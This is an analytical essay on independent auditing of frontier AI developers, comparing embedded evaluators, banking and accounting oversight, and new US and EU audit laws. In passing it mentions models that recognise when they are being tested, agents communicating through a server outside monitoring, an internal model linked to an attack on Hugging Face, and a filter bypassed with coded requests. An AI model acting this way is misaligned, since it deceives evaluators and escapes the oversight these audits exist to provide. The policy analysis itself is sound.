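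The familiarity that accountants warn about is a greater risk for evaluators who share an office with the company's staff. It is too early to know whether this has affected METR's team at Anthropic. METR's earlier work suggests that a good relationship can survive harsh criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One fault was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about its use of models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months later, but METR had written the review before any of its staff worked in Anthropic's offices.

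Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most evaluators, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on developers' permission, and no law stops Anthropic from asking the team to leave. Doing so after such a public announcement would embarrass Anthropic, and readers would wonder what METR had found. The risk of embarrassment protects evaluators less if a company can let an agreement expire quietly, or keep the evaluators but gradually narrow what they see.

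The developers fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both measures would reduce leaks but have serious drawbacks. Few employees will speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague watches. Evaluators limited to one company at a time would also lose much of the benefit of comparing several, which is one of Apollo's main reasons for using outsiders.

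Evaluators can protect secrets in less harmful ways. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a few of its own staff can see. But in August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for public models only, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

OpenAI's terms also fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. When Amodei pledged in September to embed evaluators with employee-level access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The November agreements give assessors "some of the same internal resources" that the company's researchers use. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but says the arrangement doesn't meet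 Altman's commitment.

OpenAI calls this a first phase and says more embedded work will follow. Apollo may not need an employee's access to examine four defined claims, and a narrow question with the right records can produce a firmer answer than a broad review. But OpenAI's employees, unlike its assessors, can investigate a suspicion in parts of the company that nobody listed in advance. In July, for example, the agents communicated through a software server that an agreement about monitoring or training might well have left out.

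### Reports so far, and other developers

The embedded teams have published little so far. METR did not attribute either of its autumn reviews of Anthropic's August risk report to the embedded team. So the best evidence for embedding still comes from short exercises, such as the three-week tests of monitoring and the six days spent on the Hugging Face attack.

Google and Meta have worked with METR on a more limited basis. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. This access goes well beyond an ordinary pre-release test, but METR still has to ask the right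 questions from outside the companies.

Most of the largest American technology companies have said they support independent evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). They haven't settled who will pay for the work, how much evaluators will see or whom they will report to.

### Resident examiners in banks

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits the parallel isn't perfect. Krell thinks it weakens Anthropic's case, since large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

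The legal difference matters more than the number of people. An American bank can't choose its examiners, withhold its records from them or send them home. By law, it also has to wait a year before it can hire a senior examiner. METR has far less power than a bank examiner but can tell the public far more, because examiners' ratings and reports are confidential.

Even examiners with these powers can become too close to a bank. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to lead a review of its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Staff described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks and avoided speaking up. One said that within three weeks of starting the job they had seen "capture", meaning that examiners had begun to take the bank's side. The interviews covered only one institution, so they can't show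 how common the problem was.

Larger studies suggest that examiners vary but are still worth having. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded the banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Because the banks couldn't choose their examiners, differences between banks don't explain the gap. The paper linked the gap mainly to state regulators' concern for their local economies, and found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

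The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of the supervisors' attention, so Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared them with similar banks that ranked lower by size in other districts. The banks with more supervision held less risky loans, and didn't grow more slowly or earn less. Close supervision therefore seems to reduce risk on average, even if some examiners are captured.

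Those supervisors could order a bank to change, but that wasn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. METR's team can publish a warning if it finds a serious weakness at Anthropic, but it can't order the company to fix it.

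## What must follow from an audit for its result to be credible?

Nearly every AI auditor so far, including METR's team at Anthropic, has handed over a report and left the company to decide what to do about it. In older fields, such as financial auditing, rules specify what the auditor checks, who sees the report, and what happens if the company fails the audit or the auditor does careless work.

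### What goes wrong when a part is missing

A developer that sets the passing threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that its model passes. Suppose a model solves 3 of an auditor's 200 hacking exercises, with no threshold agreed beforehand. The developer can argue that three is a low number, and an auditor who hopes for more work may accept this. If both had agreed in writing before the test that two or more successes would require stronger safeguards, anybody could see that the model needed them.

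The audit report also has to reach the people who rely on the result. If only the developer has a copy, the developer can announce that the model "passed an independent audit" without mentioning that the auditors had three weeks and never saw the weights. Publication lets other specialists find the auditor's mistakes. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results for this reason, and that doing so would encourage more thorough reviews.

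A named person should sign the report. When forty people work on an audit, each can assume that somebody else checked the difficult part, but a lead auditor who signs the report puts their own career at risk. Accounting firms have had to name the partner in charge of each American public company's audit since 2017. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Carcello and Li (2013) found that British companies' accounts became more reliable after auditors had to sign in their own names, but Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found no consistent improvement in the United States. Signing takes almost no effort, so even a small benefit would justify requiring it.

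Somebody must also have a duty to act on what the auditors find. Suppose they report that the June system's filter misses requests written in a simple code, and the developer launches it anyway. A rule could require the developer either to carry out each recommendation or to publish its reasons for refusing. If the filter later failed as the auditors had described, a court or a regulator could read those reasons. A stricter rule, forbidding the launch until the auditors were satisfied, would give a veto to a private firm that can be wrong.

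Liability for careless auditing is harder to arrange. A lender called Ultramares lost its money after relying on accountants who had certified the books of an insolvent rubber importer. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled that the accountants could be liable to the lender for fraud but not for carelessness alone, because otherwise a single mistake could expose them to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of. American states have since adopted different rules, and federal law lets investors sue auditors over some errors in the documents for a new share issue.

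A user who is harmed by the June system is in much the same position as Ultramares. If every such user could sue the auditor, few firms would audit a product with millions of users for $500,000. If none could, a careless auditor would risk only its reputation, and that risk didn't deter Arthur Andersen. A sensible compromise might be to cap an auditor's liability at several times its fee and require insurance to cover it, with no cap for an auditor who knowingly signs a false report.

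### Who inspects the auditors?

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's auditing practice in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which came out about a month after Enron collapsed.

Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that answers to the federal markets regulator, the SEC. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. The board writes auditing standards and can fine or ban firms and individuals. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an accounting firm can't punish it by withholding money.

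The inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on at least one important point. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and about 20% at the four largest American firms. The company accounts in these audits may still have been correct, since an auditor can reach the right answer without enough evidence. Inspectors also choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better.

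The rate was 29% in 2020, when the board had already been inspecting firms for more than fifteen years, and it rose sharply after that. Audits may have got worse or inspectors may have got stricter, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

Comparisons between inspected and uninspected auditors are more informative. For years, some governments, including China's, barred the board from inspecting auditors on their territory whose clients sold shares in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors whom the board could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly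 to earnings surprises once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted reported earnings more.

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so both papers rely on indirect measures. Countries that bar inspectors may also differ in other ways that affect their auditors. But the papers use different methods and both suggest that inspections help, so the case for inspecting auditors is fairly strong.

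Inspections also create an incentive to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly by hiring people from the board, and reviewed some of the work again before inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. KPMG could look better under inspection than it usually was, as can a model that recognises when it is being tested.

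An inspector of AI auditors could rerun 20 of the 200 hacking exercises on the stored checkpoint. If the auditor had invented 10 of the 200 results, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about two times in three.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would need protection from politics as well as from the industry. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, and given its work to the SEC, although that provision was removed in the Senate.

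### The new rules on AI audits

Governments began writing rules for AI audits in earnest in 2026. The table compares the main American rules with the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act.

| Rule | Who is audited | How often | By whom | What is published | What a failed audit triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Every year from 2028 | An outside auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Nothing automatic; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
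| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Companies that choose an audit | No set interval | A registered auditor, who may also earn a state designation | Details of the auditor; the report goes to the company | No set penalty; the audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest AI developers | Depends on the final text | An independent organisation | Developers' reports on models and safety incidents | Depends on the final text |
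| White House Accord | Companies that signed it | No set interval | An outside auditor or evaluator who works with the company | Nothing required | A board committee should make sure that the company fixes problems; no penalty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general models sold in the EU | Before release, with later updates | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code | Summaries where needed; full reports go to the EU's AI Office | Nothing automatic; the European Commission can order fixes, restrict a model or fine the developer |

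None of the laws already in force or signed makes a bad audit result stop a release automatically.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to regulate the largest AI developers, and it went further than both by requiring an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it.

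Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. From January 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result.

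This covers more parts of an accountable audit than any other American law, but it leaves the developer to write most of the criteria. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, but the law doesn't set them. Suppose the June developer's framework requires extra safeguards only if a model solves at least half of the hacking exercises. An auditor could confirm that the company applied this rule correctly and recommend a stricter one, but the company could legally ignore the recommendation.

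The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An auditor working under it would have had no reason to examine GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's antisemitic posts.

Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from the published report if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. This seems reasonable for the public version, but the law also entitles the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency only to a redacted version when they ask for the report. A state official who suspects that the company has used a trade secret claim to hide an embarrassing finding may have to go to court to read it.

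Illinois's penalties are low. The state's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so a developer could skip its first audit and pay no more than the audit would have cost. It would probably still hire an auditor, because of the bad publicity and the higher penalties for later violations. European fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

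Another weakness is that the law doesn't protect safety staff who report serious dangers to the outside auditor. It covers only reports to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, an employee might well want that protection before speaking frankly to an auditor. Other Illinois law may still cover them, but adding auditors to this law would be an easy amendment.

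The Act also requires something close to a quarterly review. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The developer writes the summary itself, and the public doesn't see it. Still, officials should learn from it, between annual audits, about internal models like the one involved in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

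### California registers auditors

James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for its auditors. They argue that the law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist yet. California, by contrast, is building a system to register and supervise auditors, but it doesn't require companies to have an audit to develop or sell an AI system there.

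From January 2029, California law will bar anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit in the state without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit checks whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law, so a test of a model's hacking ability may fall outside the definition if it is unrelated to compliance.

A registered auditor must give the company a signed and dated report that sets out the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and they must keep their records for ten years. Registered accountants can meet many of these requirements by following their own profession's rules. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

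Legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and immediately ask the company for a job.

The state can investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint and can remove one who broke the rules, but the law doesn't require it to inspect auditors no one has complained about. A company that paid for a lenient audit won't complain, and nobody else will see the report, so the most likely complainants are the auditor's own employees. The law protects them if they report misconduct.

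A second law creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their proposed tests and methods to the state and show that they are competent and independent. The state must write procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses or false statements. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on funding changes that could affect its independence.

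Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026 and issued an executive order nine days later to speed them up. According to Mondaq (2026), the state must now publish the criteria for IVOs by May 2027 and open the register that year, over a year ahead of the legal deadline. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November, prepared with national experts, on whether IVOs should work inside the leading developers and verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. The experts were also to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models and wider reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of a model.

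Having IVOs verify risk assessments would be the most significant of these changes. At present, California's most carefully vetted auditors might have no legally required work, while Illinois will require audits without vetting the auditors. If developers used California's IVOs for their Illinois audits, each state's law would make up for much of what the other lacks.

### Washington and Brussels

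The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a national audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to determine whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

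An Illinois auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its plan, while an auditor under the FRONTIER Act would also have to judge whether the plan was good enough. That would prevent a developer from passing with a weak plan, but it would also require a private organisation to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, unless Congress or a regulator did so first. A federal law could also replace part of the Illinois one, because Illinois can let developers comply by following federal rules that are at least roughly as strict and include independent audits.

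On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page document. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings. The National Law Review notes that the accord contains no standards for choosing auditors, no duty to publish their reports and no penalties. The accord also doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem.

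The arrangement is sensible and similar to how banks and public companies manage risk. But a company could meet the accord's terms by hiring a friendly auditor for a week and sending the report to three directors. According to the document, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Until then, the accord's main use may be to make it harder for the signatories to argue that such a law would be unworkable.

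The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power over developers but relies less on formal audits. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of the leading developers signed the Act's code of practice in 2025. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

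The AI Office can also demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. An outside evaluator's finding can therefore reach a body with the legal power to restrict the model. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how readily it will do so.

### Should passing an audit protect a company in court?

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers some legal protection for having their models audited. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged their property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person harmed produced enough evidence to overcome that presumption (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

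The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", and an analysis for the California Legislature also said the bill would create a shield against liability.

Supporters of protecting audited developers from some lawsuits reasonably argue that it gives developers a reason to take part in voluntary audits. Without that protection, a developer gains little from inviting outsiders to look for its faults, especially if their report could be used against it in court. The protection also rewards careful companies over those that never check, and makes the cost of selling AI more predictable, which matters most to small developers that couldn't survive one large claim.

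A certificate's protection can be worth the same to a developer whether the audit is good or bad. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in claims, and a certificate would cut this by a quarter, saving $10 million. A thorough audit costs $3 million and a light one $300,000. If both lead to the same certificate, the developer saves a net $7 million with the thorough audit and $9.7 million with the light one. The protection therefore gives the developer a reason to join the scheme, but also a reason to choose the weaker auditor.

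A certificate may also deter the people best placed to expose a bad audit. Someone who sues a developer can usually force it to hand over internal documents, which may show that the auditors missed something obvious. If the certificate makes most such cases look hopeless, lawyers won't bring them and the documents will stay private.

Legislators dropped the presumption. In August 2026 they also removed a proposed state commission and a requirement for the state to develop safety standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed these removals but still thought a state scheme for verifiers was premature. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm that an AI system caused.

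According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could also count against the company. If the auditors warned in June that coded requests got past the filter, and someone used one in September to get instructions for a poison, the audit report would be excellent evidence that the company knew about the fault. A company might therefore avoid the audit or press for vague wording.

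The final wording seems better than the presumption, because it lets a judge or jury give a year-long examination more weight than a three-week one. But it gives developers less certainty, so fewer may volunteer. Illinois makes the audit compulsory, so it doesn't need to offer a reward. Its law doesn't protect developers from lawsuits under other laws, although injured people can't sue under the Act itself.

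If a legislature does offer protection, it could limit the damage by tying the protection to the audit's scope and thoroughness. An audit of biological risks would then give no protection in a case about a cyberattack, and a more thorough audit would give more protection. In the example above, if the light audit cut claims by only 5%, the developer would be $1.7 million ahead with it and $7 million ahead with the thorough one, so it would have a reason to choose the better auditor. The protection should also end when the system changes materially, and a developer that misled its auditors should lose it altogether.

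### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. The employer must have had the audit done within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. This calculation is much simpler than measuring whether a language model might help build a weapon, so the law should have been a comparatively easy test of compulsory audits.

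For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the city and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers without audit reports did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and lets each employer decide whether its tool does so. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a posted report uses no such tool, has decided its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law.

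The city also did little to find out which employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

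Few complaints were likely, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision, let alone that nobody had audited it. California's register of AI auditors will also depend on complaints, and the public will know even less about how an auditor did its work than applicants know about hiring tools.

Employers that publish an audit don't have to act on it. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply with it while using a tool that has a ratio of 0.4, although it might be sued under older discrimination laws. The risk of a lawsuit gives an employer with bad results a reason to decide that the audit law doesn't cover its tool.

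The Illinois law avoids the worst of these problems. It defines its largest developers by revenue and computing power, so fewer companies can decide for themselves that it doesn't apply, and large developers must file a disclosure with the state from January 2027. The list would have perhaps half a dozen names, so an official could quickly see whose audit was missing. It would be harder to tell whether the audits were any good, and Illinois has not assigned anyone to check.

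### The European audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest existing parallel to an annual audit of AI developers. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to the public.

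The law has several provisions that the American rules lack. A platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations within a month and give reasons for any it won't carry out. It can remove confidential material from the published report, but the European Commission gets the full version. An auditor can't sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

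Platforms published the first reports in late November 2024. Large accounting firms had done most of the audits, as they may in Illinois. The reports covered a period that began in August 2023, so some of the conduct they described was 15 months old. A developer can launch a language model, update it several times and withdraw it in that time.

The auditors also lacked clear criteria, because the law requires platforms to take "reasonable" and "effective" measures against risks without defining these words. They often had to start from the benchmarks that the platforms used to judge themselves. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but judging whether it has done enough to protect teenagers' mental health is much harder. Two careful auditors could both follow the rules and reach opposite conclusions about the latter.

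The overall opinion in a platform audit is a poor summary because, under the Commission's detailed rules, failing a single duty makes it negative. A platform that met nearly all its duties can get the same result as one that met hardly any. Several platforms received negative opinions in the first round and carried on operating. Readers have to read hundreds of pages to learn which failures matter, and few users will do that. An AI audit should therefore report on each danger separately.

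Compulsory audits may also encourage companies to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do this when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's two audit laws, worries more about voluntary testing that companies do for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both could be right, because a law can make a company hire an auditor and open its records but can't easily make its engineers want to know what is wrong.

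The regulator's own investigations have so far had clearer consequences than the audits. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports came out. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had the staff and legal powers to complete the case.
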